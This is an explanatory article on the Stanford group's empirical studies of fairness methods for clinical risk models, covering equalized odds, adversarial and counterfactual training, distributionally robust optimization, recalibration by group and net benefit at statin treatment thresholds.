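# Nigam Shah's empirical research on algorithmic fairness in clinical risk prediction

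## Risk scores, fairness criteria and the first studies, 2018–2019

A clinical risk model uses a patient's medical record to estimate the probability of an outcome such as death in hospital or a heart attack within ten years. Doctors use this estimate, called a risk score, to decide whom to treat. A model that errs more often for one group of patients than for another can therefore distribute the benefits of treatment unevenly. By the late 2010s, computer scientists had proposed several mathematical criteria for fairness and training methods to enforce them. Between 2018 and 2022, a group at Stanford University tested whether these methods help patients.

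Nigam Shah, who leads the research group, is a professor of medicine at Stanford and chief data scientist of its hospital system. Stephen Pfohl, now at Google Research, was lead author of most of the papers as a doctoral student. Agata Foryciarz, a Stanford computer scientist, led one of the later papers and co-wrote several more. In his doctoral defence, *Recommendations for algorithmic fairness assessments of predictive models in healthcare*, Pfohl (2021) raised two questions that apply to the whole series of papers, namely whether training should include explicit fairness constraints and how to build models that predict well for each group of patients.

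### From a risk score to a treatment

Doctors offer a treatment to patients whose risk score reaches a decision threshold. The Stanford group repeatedly used the example of statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs. *Cholesterol Management* (Hoover, 2019) summarised the 2018 US cholesterol guideline for family doctors. Under that guideline, doctors estimated a patient's ten-year risk of a first heart attack or stroke with a published formula, the Pooled Cohort Equations. Cardiologists group these events with fatal coronary heart disease as atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease (ASCVD). Patients aged 40 to 75 without diabetes qualified for a moderate-intensity statin if they had moderately raised cholesterol and a risk of 7.5% or more.

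The Stanford studies date from the time of the 7.5% rule, which has since been replaced. The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* replaced the 2018 guideline. According to Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, the new threshold for treatment is a ten-year risk of 5%, calculated with newer equations called PREVENT.

A risk score is calibrated if predicted risk matches observed risk, so that about 10% of patients scored at 10% have the outcome. The AUC measures only ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome scores higher than one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Doubling every patient's predicted risk would make a calibrated model miscalibrated without changing its AUC. Other measures depend on the threshold. The true positive rate is the share of patients with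 the outcome whose scores reach the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of patients without the outcome whose scores reach it. The false negative rate is the share of patients with the outcome whose scores fall below it.

Fairness criteria compare these quantities across groups. Calibration is a fairness criterion when it must hold within every group. Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group, whatever the groups' actual rates of disease. Equalized odds requires groups to have equal true positive rates among patients who have the outcome and equal false positive rates among those who do not. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, distinguish equalized odds at one threshold from a stricter version that requires the whole distribution of scores to match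 across groups among patients with the same outcome. The error rates then match at any threshold a doctor sets.

### Why the criteria conflict

In a hypothetical example, a model gives each patient in two groups of 1,000 a risk score of either 5% or 15%. The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, and doctors treat everyone who scores 7.5% or higher. The groups differ only in how many patients are at high risk.

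| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients scored 5% | 800 | 400 |
| Patients scored 15% (treated) | 200 | 600 |
| Patients who have the outcome | 40 + 30 = 70 | 20 + 90 = 110 |
| True positive rate | 30/70 = 43% | 90/110 = 82% |
| False positive rate | 170/930 = 18% | 510/890 = 57% |

Equalized odds fails badly here, and so does demographic parity, since doctors treat 20% of group A and 60% of group B. Yet every patient's predicted risk is correct, and patients with the same score get the same treatment regardless of group. The AUC, counting ties as half, is 0.62 in both groups, so comparing AUCs does not reveal the gap.

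Doctors could equalise the rates by drawing lots. If they treat a random 28% of group A's patients at 5% risk, and withhold treatment from a random 28% of group B's patients at 15% risk, both groups end up with a true positive rate of 59% and a false positive rate of 41%. But about 225 people in group A then take a drug that their risk does not warrant, and 168 in group B go without it although their risk warrants it.

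Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that the conflict is general. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups among people who have the outcome, and the same average score among people who do not. In the example, patients who have the outcome have an average score of 9.3% in group A and 13.2% in group B, so the second condition fails. All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal rates of the outcome. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal rates. The theorem covers any method of assigning scores, including human judgement.

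Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a closely related result by way of an identity. Write p for the share of a group that has the outcome, and PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of those above the threshold who have it. Then:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × true positive rate

In the example, PPV is 15% in both groups but p is 7% in one and 11% in the other, so the two error rates cannot both be equal across the groups. Chouldechova's own case was COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists had called it biased because its error rates differed by race, and its makers had defended it by saying that its predictive value did not. Both observations could be true because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants.

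Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, argue that the choice of which fairness criterion to relax in a clinic, which mathematics does not settle, depends on the decision being made. Some predictions are "polar", meaning that every patient would prefer the same end of the scale, as when a score rations organs for transplant. Patients' claims then compete, and fairness between groups is at issue. When a treatment has both benefits and harms, patients and doctors both want an accurate risk estimate. Statins for prevention fit this second description fairly well, which weakens the case for equal error rates. Biased data remain a problem, however. Paulus and Kent point out that records show more thyroid and breast cancer in affluent communities partly because doctors there look for it more, and a model trained on such records will treat the extra diagnoses as extra disease.

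### An adversary for heart disease risk

The Stanford group's first study, *Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk* (Pfohl, Coulet and colleagues, 2018), aimed to equalise error rates across groups. It responded to evidence that the Pooled Cohort Equations overestimated risk for women and for Chinese patients, and underestimated it for Korean women. Underestimates can lead to preventable heart attacks, and overestimates to side effects from needless drugs. The researchers decided against demographic parity because it can prevent a model from using clinical facts that are tied to both the group and the disease. They chose equalized odds instead, which a perfect predictor can satisfy.

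The cohort consisted of 250,509 patients from Stanford's hospital records who were aged 40 or over and had no history of cardiovascular disease and no recent prescription for a cholesterol-lowering drug. Of these, 3,388 (1.35%) had an ASCVD event during an average follow-up of 2.9 years. The rate was 2.7% among the 9,018 Black patients, 1.4% among the 136,348 white patients and 0.5% among the 30,300 whose race was not recorded. The model used about 200,000 yes-or-no features, one for each diagnosis, prescription, test order or other item that could appear in a patient's record. The features showed whether a laboratory test had taken place but not its result.

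The method sets two neural networks against each other. One predicts the ASCVD event. The other, the adversary, receives the first network's risk score together with the patient's true outcome, and tries to guess the patient's group. Training alternates between them. The adversary learns to guess better, and then the predictor adjusts its parameters to minimise

error in predicting the outcome − λ × error of the adversary

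so that it gains both by predicting well and by leaving the adversary in the dark. The weight λ sets the balance. The true outcome matters in this design because, with the score alone, the adversary could exploit the plain fact that one group has more heart attacks, and the predictor would have to hide that difference, which amounts to demographic parity. Given the outcome, the adversary can profit only from differences among patients whose outcomes were the same. If it can do no better than chance, the scores satisfy the strict version of equalized odds.

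Pfohl and colleagues trained one standard model and three adversarial ones, one each for race, gender and age. At the 7.5% threshold, they measured how much each error rate varied across groups, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean).

| Attribute | Spread of false negative rates, standard → adversarial | Spread of false positive rates, standard → adversarial | AUC for all patients, standard → adversarial |
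|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.267 → 0.044 | 0.451 → 0.563 | 0.773 → 0.742 |
| Gender | 0.118 → 0.007 | 0.477 → 0.231 | 0.773 → 0.743 |
| Age | 0.347 → 0.043 | 0.927 → 0.522 | 0.773 → 0.694 |

False negative rates came much closer together. Pfohl and colleagues wrote that the variability of both error rates fell greatly, but in their own figures for race, the spread of false positive rates rose by a quarter. This happened even though score distributions became much more similar across racial groups, both among patients who had an event and among those who did not. Evidently, aligning the whole range of scores did not guarantee alignment at the threshold where a doctor decides. Part of the problem was that under standard training, patients of unknown race had scores that differed from everyone else's. Adversarial training moved their scores closer to those of the other five groups, but disrupted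 the existing agreement among those five.

The model performed worse for some of the patients whom the method was supposed to protect. With the race adversary, the AUC dropped from 0.785 to 0.740 for Black patients and from 0.726 to 0.704 for Asian patients. It rose only for Hispanic patients and those recorded as "other", by less than 0.01 each.

The paper's account of calibration is harder to follow, because it lists calibration among the losses but then reports an improvement. The Brier score (the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, lower being better) fell from 0.0143 to between 0.0136 and 0.0138. This is weak evidence of better calibration, because the Brier score also depends on how well a model ranks patients, and when events are rare, low predictions for everyone can score well. A model that gave every patient the same 1.35% risk would score about 0.0133 at this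 cohort's event rate, better than all four models, but would be useless for choosing whom to treat. The group's later work on ASCVD found that enforcing equalized odds worsens calibration.

The guideline's 7.5% threshold also does not match the model's scores, because it refers to risk over ten years and the model predicted events over a follow-up of about three. A patient who scored 7.5% on the model was thus at considerably higher risk than one at the guideline's threshold. Partly for this reason, Pfohl and colleagues warned against comparing their model directly with the Pooled Cohort Equations. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how adversarial training changes scores than of who would have received a statin.

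### Counterfactual patients

Equalized odds constrains group averages, so a model can satisfy it for women as a whole and still treat some women, or some subgroup of women, arbitrarily. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019) tried to apply the criterion to individuals by asking whether a patient's prediction would have changed had the patient belonged to another group.

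Earlier work by Matt Kusner and colleagues had defined a predictor as counterfactually fair if its prediction for a person would stay the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. This is too strict for medicine, since a patient of another age or sex might have had a different outcome, and a good model's prediction should reflect that. The Stanford version, called individual equalized counterfactual odds, requires equal predictions only when the real and counterfactual patients have the same outcome.

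Nobody observes counterfactual patients, so the group had to generate them. They assumed a simple causal graph in which a patient's group and a set of unobserved background factors together produce both the medical record and the outcome. A variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data into hidden variables and reconstructs the data from them, supplied the estimates. It inferred a patient's background factors from the record, switched the group label, and generated the record and outcome that would have followed. The predictor then trained on a sum of three terms:

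error on the real patient + λ₁ × error on the counterfactual patients + λ₂ × squared gap between the real and counterfactual scores

The third term is a fairness penalty. It compares scores on the log-odds scale, only for pairs with the same outcome, and λ₂ sets how much weight violations get.

The data came from 129,633 adults admitted to hospital at Stanford from 2010 onwards, with one admission per patient. The group set the prediction time at just before midnight on the day of admission. They predicted death in hospital (2.3% of patients) and a stay of seven days or more (20.1%), and repeated the analysis for race, gender and age.

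For long stays, with race as the attribute, fairness improved with little loss in predictive performance. The average penalty term fell about a thousandfold as λ₂ rose from 0 to 10, while the AUC stayed between 0.843 and 0.845, compared with 0.851 for a baseline model that used none of these methods. When the penalty had little or no weight, switching a patient's race to Black raised the predicted chance of a long stay on average, even where the outcome stayed the same, and switching a Black patient to any other group lowered it. Modest values of λ₂ greatly reduced these differences.

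For predicting death, however, the AUC fell from a baseline of 0.893 to 0.859 even with λ₂ at zero, so the rest of the procedure was already reducing performance. At the two highest settings of λ₂, it fell to 0.800. A loss of that size would be hard to defend in a model meant to identify patients at risk of dying.

All of these gains in fairness exist only in the generated data. The graph treats a patient's group as independent of the background factors, so any association between race and the medical record counts as an effect of race. If something outside the graph produces part of that association, the counterfactual patients are wrong, and no amount of hospital data will reveal the mistake, because very different causal explanations can fit the same records equally well. Pfohl and colleagues offered no guarantee that their method recovers the true causal effects, and they accepted that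 a model that passes their test may still be unfair. This nearly rules out using the criterion to certify a hospital's model, though it is more persuasive as a definition of fairness to an individual.

In the 2018 paper, Shah's group had already doubted that equal error rates would serve patients in the long run and had suggested causal definitions of fairness as a promising alternative. The group used a causal definition in the 2019 paper, but in both studies it assumed that fairness could be built into the model by choosing the right criterion, adding it to the training objective, and raising its weight until the differences between patient groups shrank to an acceptable size.

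## Training models for equality between groups or for the worst-served group, 2020–2021

In both early studies, training a model to be fairer reduced its predictive performance. But each study tried one method on one hospital's patients, so the loss might have been specific to that method or that data. In 2020, Pfohl and colleagues measured the loss more systematically by training models to predict several outcomes on three databases and increasing the weight on a fairness penalty in steps.

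### What fairness penalties cost

Each model minimised

average prediction error + λ × R

where R is zero if the model meets a fairness criterion and grows with the violation. Setting λ to zero gives standard training.

The experiment covered demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity, which is the half of equalized odds that concerns patients who have the outcome. For each criterion, Pfohl and colleagues wrote R in two ways. The simpler version compares average scores. For demographic parity it is

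R = sum over groups of (mean score in the group − mean score of all patients)²

with scores on a logarithmic scale. For equal opportunity, the means cover only patients who had the outcome, and equalized odds adds a matching sum for patients who did not. Two groups can have the same mean score and still differ, for instance if one has more patients at both extremes. The other version of R therefore compares whole distributions, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy that is zero only when the distributions coincide. Three criteria in two versions make six penalties.

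| Database | Patients | Outcomes | Attributes | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford hospital records | 198,644 | Death in hospital; stay of 7 days or more; readmission within 30 days | Race and ethnicity, sex, age | 9 |
| Optum (US insurance claims) | 8,074,571 | Stay of 7 days or more; readmission within 30 days | Sex, age | 4 |
| MIMIC-III (intensive care at a Boston hospital) | 26,170 | Death in intensive care; death in hospital; intensive-care stay over 3 days; over 7 days | Race and ethnicity, sex, age | 12 |

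Pfohl and colleagues applied all six penalties to each of the 25 combinations, using ten values of λ between 0.001 and 10, for a total of 1,500 settings.

Standard training produced models that were well calibrated but ranked patients better in some groups than in others. For predicting readmission at Stanford, the AUC was 0.78 for Asian patients, 0.77 for Hispanic patients, 0.71 for white patients and 0.66 for Black patients. Yet average predicted risk exceeded observed risk by less than one percentage point in every group.

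Penalties for equalized odds and equal opportunity lowered performance in nearly every group, including those for which the standard model had performed poorly. Performance fell further as λ rose, and calibration within groups generally worsened too.

Discarding information is always one way to reduce R, because a model that gives every patient the same score satisfies all three criteria perfectly. The strict version of equalized odds also requires the same AUC in every group. If medical records predict readmission better for Asian patients than for Black patients, and nothing in the data can raise the AUC for Black patients, the model can meet the criterion only by predicting worse for Asian patients. Something similar seems to have happened in the readmission models when age groups were compared. At λ = 10, a penalty for equal opportunity reduced the violation of demographic parity, which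 it did not target, from 0.041 to 0.001, and AUC fell sharply in every age group.

Demographic parity penalties had more varied effects: some did as much damage as the other penalties, some changed little, and a few helped. For readmission at Stanford, one raised the AUC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69 at λ = 3.6. This gain may be due to chance, because the test set was a tenth of the cohort and would have contained only about 45 readmitted Black patients, too few to measure a difference of 0.03 reliably.

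In the Stanford readmission models that compared men and women, a heavy penalty meant to reduce the violation of equal opportunity instead increased it from 0.0056 to 0.0069. This may be partly because Pfohl and colleagues used one measure of the distance between distributions to train the models and another to evaluate them.

The design may overstate how much training for fairness worsens a model's performance. Pfohl and colleagues chose each network's settings, such as its size and learning rate, for the unpenalised model and kept them when they added a penalty. They also warned that constrained optimisation might produce milder trade-offs. A penalty adds to the training loss for every violation, however small, whereas a constraint sets a limit on the violation and training minimises prediction error within that limit.

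Some more recent evidence comes from a study of treatment for opioid addiction, *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026), which reports broadly similar AUCs across groups but different true and false positive rates. Exponentiated gradient reduction, a form of constrained training, narrowed the gap in false positive rates between Black and white patients to 1.1 percentage points in a logistic regression predicting which patients would leave treatment early. But narrower gaps often came with higher error rates for at least one group, whether the method was constrained training, reweighting or separate thresholds. With separate thresholds, the false positive rate sometimes rose for both groups while the gap between them shrank. Constrained training may reduce the added errors that come with equalizing groups, but it has not eliminated them.

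### Raising the minimum

If a model has an AUC of 0.80 for one group and 0.70 for another, lowering the higher figure to 0.70 achieves equality but helps nobody. To avoid this problem, the Stanford group tried instead to make the model perform as well as possible for whichever group it served worst, in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). Worsening predictions for the better-served group does not help meet this goal, because the lower AUC stays at 0.70. The study appeared as a preprint in 2021 and in *Scientific Reports* in February 2022.

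The main method under test was distributionally robust optimization (DRO), in a version for known groups that Shiori Sagawa and colleagues had introduced. Standard training minimises the average error over all patients, so a group that makes up 4% of the cohort has about 4% of the influence. DRO gives each group a weight w and changes the weights during training. As Pfohl and colleagues describe it, the algorithm alternates between updating the weights and updating the model:

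1. For each group, calculate the model's average error ℓ on a small batch of patients.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × ℓ), where η sets the speed of adjustment, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Change the model's parameters slightly to reduce the weighted sum of the groups' errors, then return to step 1 with a new batch.

Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 each, and the model's error is 0.15 for one and 0.05 for the other. With η = 1, one update moves the weights to about 0.525 and 0.475. If the errors stayed the same for ten updates, the weights would reach 0.73 and 0.27. By then the model would be learning mainly from the group with the larger error, and the weights would keep shifting until the errors were equal or the larger one could not be reduced further.

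Deciding which group is worst off is difficult because cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in training, depends heavily on how common the outcome is. In the Stanford cohort, 4.1% of patients aged 75 to 89 died in hospital, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30 to 44. A model that gave every patient the average risk for their age group would have an error of about 0.17 in the older group and 0.04 in the younger one. DRO would therefore concentrate on the oldest patients even if the model already predicted their deaths as well as possible.

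Pfohl and colleagues tested five variants of DRO, partly to deal with this problem. One used the plain error, and another subtracted the part of the error that comes from the outcome rate alone. Two more adjusted for group size, in opposite directions, since a model can overfit small groups more easily. The fifth, which was new, updated the weights according to each group's AUC while still training the model's parameters on cross-entropy. Training directly for AUC would probably have left the scores miscalibrated.

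Pfohl and colleagues also tested simpler alternatives to DRO. They trained a separate model for each group, and they tried balanced sampling, in which every batch contains equal numbers from each group. They also trained many ordinary models and picked the one with the best result for its worst-served group. They compared DRO and these alternatives with standard training on five tasks. Three used data from 212,140 patients at Stanford to predict death in hospital, a long stay and readmission. The other two predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care, for 21,139 patients in MIMIC-III and 30,680 in eICU, a database that covers many US hospitals.

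When models were trained in the standard way to predict in-hospital death at Stanford, the worst-served racial or ethnic group depended on the measure. The overall AUC was 0.827, and the lowest AUC for any group was 0.80, for white patients, who made up more than half the cohort. Calibration was poorer for Black patients, whose predicted and observed risks differed by an average of 0.65 percentage points, compared with 0.27 points for the whole cohort.

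Few of the alternatives improved on these results.

| Alternative to standard training | Main gains in predicting death in hospital at Stanford |
|---|---|
| Separate model for each group | Calibration error lower by 0.0030 at ages 18–29 and by 0.0027 at ages 30–44 |
| Balanced sampling | Calibration error lower by 0.0035 for Black patients |
| Choosing the model with the best worst-group AUC | AUC higher by about 0.007 overall and for women, and by 0.013 for patients of "other" race or ethnicity |
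| DRO | Calibration error lower by 0.0037 at ages 75–89 |

Balanced sampling's gain for Black patients is large relative to the starting error of 0.0065, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.0005 to 0.0089, so the true improvement could be trivial. With so many comparisons behind the table, a few gains would probably appear by chance. Choosing models by worst-group AUC did not raise it on new patients, and it made calibration worse overall. When the groups were age bands, DRO lowered AUC and increased calibration error, especially for younger patients. These effects were largest for the variant that used AUC to set the weights and smallest for the variant that corrected for outcome rates.

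Results on the other tasks supported DRO even less. For predicting readmission, no alternative improved on standard training. For predicting long stays, some alternatives improved overall calibration but did not reduce the prediction error. With few exceptions, standard training performed best in both intensive-care databases, whether measured overall, for the worst-served group or for each group separately.

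One likely reason is that the model did not have to fit one group worse to fit another better. A large neural network whose inputs include a patient's age, sex and race can learn different patterns for different groups. Giving a small group more weight then adds no information about that group, and mostly makes the model depend more on the same few patients. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledged that benefits might appear with simpler models, smaller cohorts or more extreme imbalance. DRO also used network settings chosen for standard training, which may have put it at some disadvantage.

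If standard training served a group poorly, they advised changing the data, either by adding patients from that group or by collecting information that makes the outcome easier to predict. They did not conclude that standard training on a large dataset is enough to make a model equitable.

### Later tests of group-robust training

Changing how the model trains has remained the most common approach to reducing bias. In 2025, *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* counted 267 papers that tried to reduce bias, and 176 of them did so during training.

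The clearest result in favour of DRO comes from prostate cancer. In *Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness‐Aware Machine Learning Models*, Do, Ranganath and colleagues (2026) predicted survival after surgery for 418,968 patients in a US cancer registry. For pairs of one patient from a group and one from outside it, they measured how often the model gave the higher risk to the patient who died sooner. Under standard training the figure was 0.678 for Black patients and 0.699 for white patients. DRO raised it to 0.696 for Black patients, and from 0.689 to 0.697 for Hispanic patients, with little loss for white patients.

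Do and colleagues also tested a penalty on differences between the groups' average predicted risk, which is almost the same as the Stanford group's simpler penalty for demographic parity. This penalty raised the figure for Black patients to 0.692, so equalising average predictions improved the ranking here, whereas the Stanford experiments had found occasional gains at best.

The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look, because Do and colleagues left race out of the model's inputs. They also used a small network, with 32 units in each layer. Without race as an input, a model cannot directly correct for a difference in risk between Black and white patients that its other inputs miss, and a measure that pairs patients across groups will show the error. Changing the groups' weights may then make up for some of the missing information. Comparing DRO with standard training that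 includes race would test this. Do and colleagues also fixed the random seed and used a single split of the data, so it is unclear how much the gain would vary between training runs.

DRO also depends on listing the right groups. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves that if the list is incomplete, DRO either does no better than standard training for some omitted group or permits a solution that is worse for it. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports experiments on image and text data in which DRO and resampling improved fairness under some groupings but reduced accuracy for the worst-served group under others. The Stanford group divided patients by one attribute at a time, so its study could not show how models performed for, say, older Black women.

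In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested the advice to collect more data. They trained models on 1,000 patients from one of 12 eICU hospitals, then added 1,000 from another. On average, the best choice of added hospital raised accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 percentage points, and the worst lowered it by 4.1. Neither the number nor the share of patients from a group in the added data reliably predicted whether that group would benefit. Even adding patients from the same hospital sometimes worsened predictions for a minority group.

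These swings partly reflect small numbers of patients. At one hospital where accuracy for Black patients sometimes fell markedly, 5% of patients were Black, or about 20 in a test set of 400. But there is other evidence that representation alone is a poor guide to performance. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) found that for some groups, including age groups in MIMIC data, a model did equally well whether its final training used only that group or excluded it.

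Tan and colleagues recommend choosing additional data carefully and then recalibrating the model, but their averages only partly support recalibration. For white patients, the worst choice of hospital led to a loss of 3.4 points before recalibration and a gain of 1.2 after it. For Black patients, the worst loss grew from 4.1 to 5.9 points, and for patients recorded as "other" it grew from 3.4 to 13.0. Pfohl and colleagues' advice therefore needs a qualification. More patients help a group if they resemble the patients the model will serve, and patients from another hospital may not.

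Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Balance*, compared methods for predicting deaths using newer intensive-care records from the same Boston hospital, and found none that was best on every measure. The test set had 4,400 cases, of which 11% were fatal. Reweighting the training data kept AUC and accuracy high, but the median true positive rate ranged from only about 15% to 45% across ethnic groups, compared with roughly 70% to 96% for the other methods. Retraining the last part of the network on equal numbers of cases from each combination of ethnicity, sex and insurance kept most of the true positives and reduced false positives.

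The choice of threshold may explain reweighting's very poor results in these figures. Al Noman and colleagues counted a patient as predicted to die if the score reached 50%. The error rates of their standard model imply that only about three in ten patients above that threshold died, so its scores were far too high. Reweighting may have lowered the scores without ranking patients any worse, in which case a lower threshold would catch many of the missed deaths. Al Noman and colleagues do not name a best method, because that would require a threshold suited to a clinical decision or an explicit weight for each kind of error.

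## Statin decisions: calibration, thresholds and net benefit, 2021–2022

Changing how models were trained had rarely improved their predictions for any group of patients. But a prediction affects a patient's health only through the treatment that follows, and two models with similar AUCs can lead to different treatments. To study how predictions affect treatment, the Stanford group needed a decision with a published rule, and they used statin prescribing. US guidelines at the time set a risk threshold of 7.5% for starting a statin and advised a high-intensity statin above 20%.

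### How a miscalibrated score moves the threshold

The committee that set the 7.5% threshold in 2013 used trial results to compare the number of patients doctors must treat to prevent one ASCVD event with the number they must treat to cause one extra case of diabetes, a known side effect of statins. At a risk of 7.5%, the first number was smaller for both moderate- and high-intensity statins. If the committee had counted an ASCVD event and a case of diabetes as equally bad, the break-even risk would have been about 2.5% for moderate intensity and 6% for high intensity. The committee considered the ASCVD event worse, which would lower those figures further. But it never specified how much worse, so the 7.5% threshold was a matter of expert judgement.

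A treatment threshold works as intended only if the scores are calibrated. If patients who score 7.5% actually have a 4% risk, doctors who follow the guideline's 7.5% threshold will start treating people at a 4% risk. If the scores are too high in only one group, doctors will treat that group at a lower actual risk than everyone else.

The Pooled Cohort Equations appear to have had this effect nationally. The newer PREVENT equations give estimates 40% to 50% lower for the same patient and are better calibrated in every demographic group, according to Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026), a condensed edition of the current guideline. A patient who scored 7.5% under the old equations would thus score around 4% under the new ones.

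The 2026 guideline also lowered its thresholds. The new threshold is a ten-year risk of 5%, but statins are reasonable from 3%, according to Khan and Eaton, and the guideline recommends high-intensity statins from 10%. With the old thresholds, the more accurate equations would have excluded many patients who had previously qualified. The guideline went as low as 3% partly because the benefits of statins in trials exceeded their harms from about that level of risk. It also made 30-year risk a ground for treatment. Nearly 25 million more US adults now qualify for statins than under the previous guideline, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026). The largest increase is among middle-aged people whose ten-year risk is low but whose 30-year risk is not.

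### Fairness adjustments at the guideline's thresholds

Foryciarz, Pfohl, Birju Patel and Shah examined the effects of two fairness adjustments at the 7.5% and 20% thresholds, in a study published as a preprint in 2021 and in *BMJ Health & Care Informatics* in 2022. The first was equalized odds, which Shah's group had proposed for ASCVD risk in its 2018 adversarial model. The second was recalibration by group, which corrects the model's scores separately for each patient group without changing the model.

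The data came from six long-running heart studies and covered 25,619 people aged 40 to 79 who had no history of cardiovascular disease and were not taking statins. Foryciarz and colleagues fitted a logistic regression using the inputs of the Pooled Cohort Equations, such as cholesterol, blood pressure and smoking, plus body mass index. They compared Black women, Black men, women of all other races, and men of all other races. For the equalized odds version, they added a penalty on differences in error rates at the two thresholds.

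They also introduced threshold calibration error, which measures calibration at the decision threshold. It is the threshold minus the observed risk of patients who score exactly at it, so a positive error means the model overestimates risk.

| | Standard training | Recalibrated by group | Equalized odds penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed risk of patients who score 7.5% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| Observed risk of patients who score 20% | 19.4% | 20.0% | 43.6% |
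| Spread of calibration error across groups at 20% (standard deviation) | 0.016 | 0.038 | 0.039 |

The equalized odds penalty reduced the standard deviation of false positive rates across the four groups from 0.094 to 0.054 at the 7.5% threshold, and the AUC fell only slightly, from 0.827 to 0.822. But the calibration error rose from 0.012 to 0.033 at 7.5% and went from 0.006 to −0.236 at 20%. Patients who scored 20% had an actual risk of about 44% (95% confidence interval 33% to 54%). Doctors who reserved high-intensity statins for scores above 20% would have withheld them from many patients at a risk of 30% or 40%. At the 7.5% threshold, they would have offered statins to people whose risk was too low to warrant them.

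Recalibration by group reduced the calibration error at the 7.5% threshold in every group. At 20%, it corrected the average error but not the errors within groups. For Black men, the model went from overestimating risk by 3 percentage points to underestimating it by 7. Both confidence intervals include zero, so calibration may not really have worsened. Only 2,562 people were available for recalibration and few of them were at high risk, so each group's calibration curve was based on very little data at 20%.

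Recalibration also widened some gaps in error rates between groups. The standard deviation of false negative rates across groups at the 7.5% treatment threshold rose from 0.020 to 0.038. The model became less fair by the standard of equalized odds, even though doctors using it would have come closer to starting treatment at the same actual risk in every group.

Good calibration overall does not guarantee similar calibration across groups. A published revision of the Pooled Cohort Equations had no calibration error at the 7.5% risk threshold across all patients, but its errors in the four groups had a standard deviation of 0.018, compared with 0.004 for the Stanford team's standard model.

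*Ensuring the Fairness of Algorithms that Predict Patient Disease Risk* (2022), an account of the study from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, concluded that recalibration matched the guideline better than equalized odds did. The figures support that comparison, but they give less support to recalibrating in every case, since the unadjusted model was the most even across groups at the 20% threshold.

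### From four outcomes to one threshold

Calibration error measures how far a treatment rule has drifted, but not how much the drift harms patients. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) calculated that harm in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*. They presented it at FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing, in June 2022.

A decision to treat or not can end in a true positive (TP), a false positive (FP), a false negative (FN) or a true negative (TN, an untreated patient who stays well). Each outcome has a value, or utility (u), to the patient. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who needs it, u(TP) − u(FN), and H the harm of treating someone who does not, u(TN) − u(FP). For a patient whose actual risk is p,

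expected gain from treatment = p × B − (1 − p) × H

The gain is zero at the optimal threshold, t = H/(H + B), and treatment is worthwhile when p is above t. A threshold of 7.5% implies that B is about 12 times H, and a threshold of 20% implies that B is 4 times H.

The formula does not include a patient's group. If the scores are calibrated in every group, and B and H are the same for everyone, one threshold is best for all groups, however much their error rates differ. If the scores are miscalibrated, doctors should move the threshold to the score at which observed risk equals t. For example, if t is 7.5% and patients who score 10% have a risk of 7.5%, the right threshold on the score is 10%.

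Net benefit adds up the gains and harms across a population. In its usual form,

net benefit = share of patients who are true positives − share who are false positives × t/(1 − t)

The factor t/(1 − t) equals H/B, so it converts needless treatments into the same units as useful ones. Calibrated net benefit is the net benefit after doctors adjust the score threshold to correct for miscalibration. Comparing the two measures distinguishes the effect of miscalibration, which a new threshold can correct, from a loss of information about who is at higher risk, which remains after the threshold changes.

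For statins, Pfohl and colleagues adapted the formula, because a statin prevents only some events and anyone who takes it may have side effects. They assumed that treatment cuts every patient's risk by the same proportion, r, and carries the same expected harm for everyone. At the threshold the harm must equal the benefit, which is r × t. Their formula then simplifies to

net benefit = r × (share treated who would have an event − t × share treated)

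This is the usual net benefit multiplied by r × (1 − t), so for a given t both versions rank models in the same order.

They estimated r from three figures: each 1 mmol/L reduction in LDL cholesterol lowers ASCVD risk by about 22%, a moderate-intensity statin lowers LDL by about 43%, and their cohort's average LDL was 3.01 mmol/L. This gives r = 1 − 0.78^(3.01 × 0.43), or 27.5%.

In the earlier two-group example, doctors treat 200 of group A's 1,000 patients, and 30 of those treated would have an event. The net benefit is 0.275 × (0.030 − 0.075 × 0.200), or 4.1 per 1,000 patients. Statins prevent about 8.3 events, and their side effects cancel half of that gain.

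| Who receives a statin | Net benefit per 1,000, group A | Net benefit per 1,000, group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who score 7.5% or more | 4.1 | 12.4 |
| Everyone | −1.4 | 9.6 |
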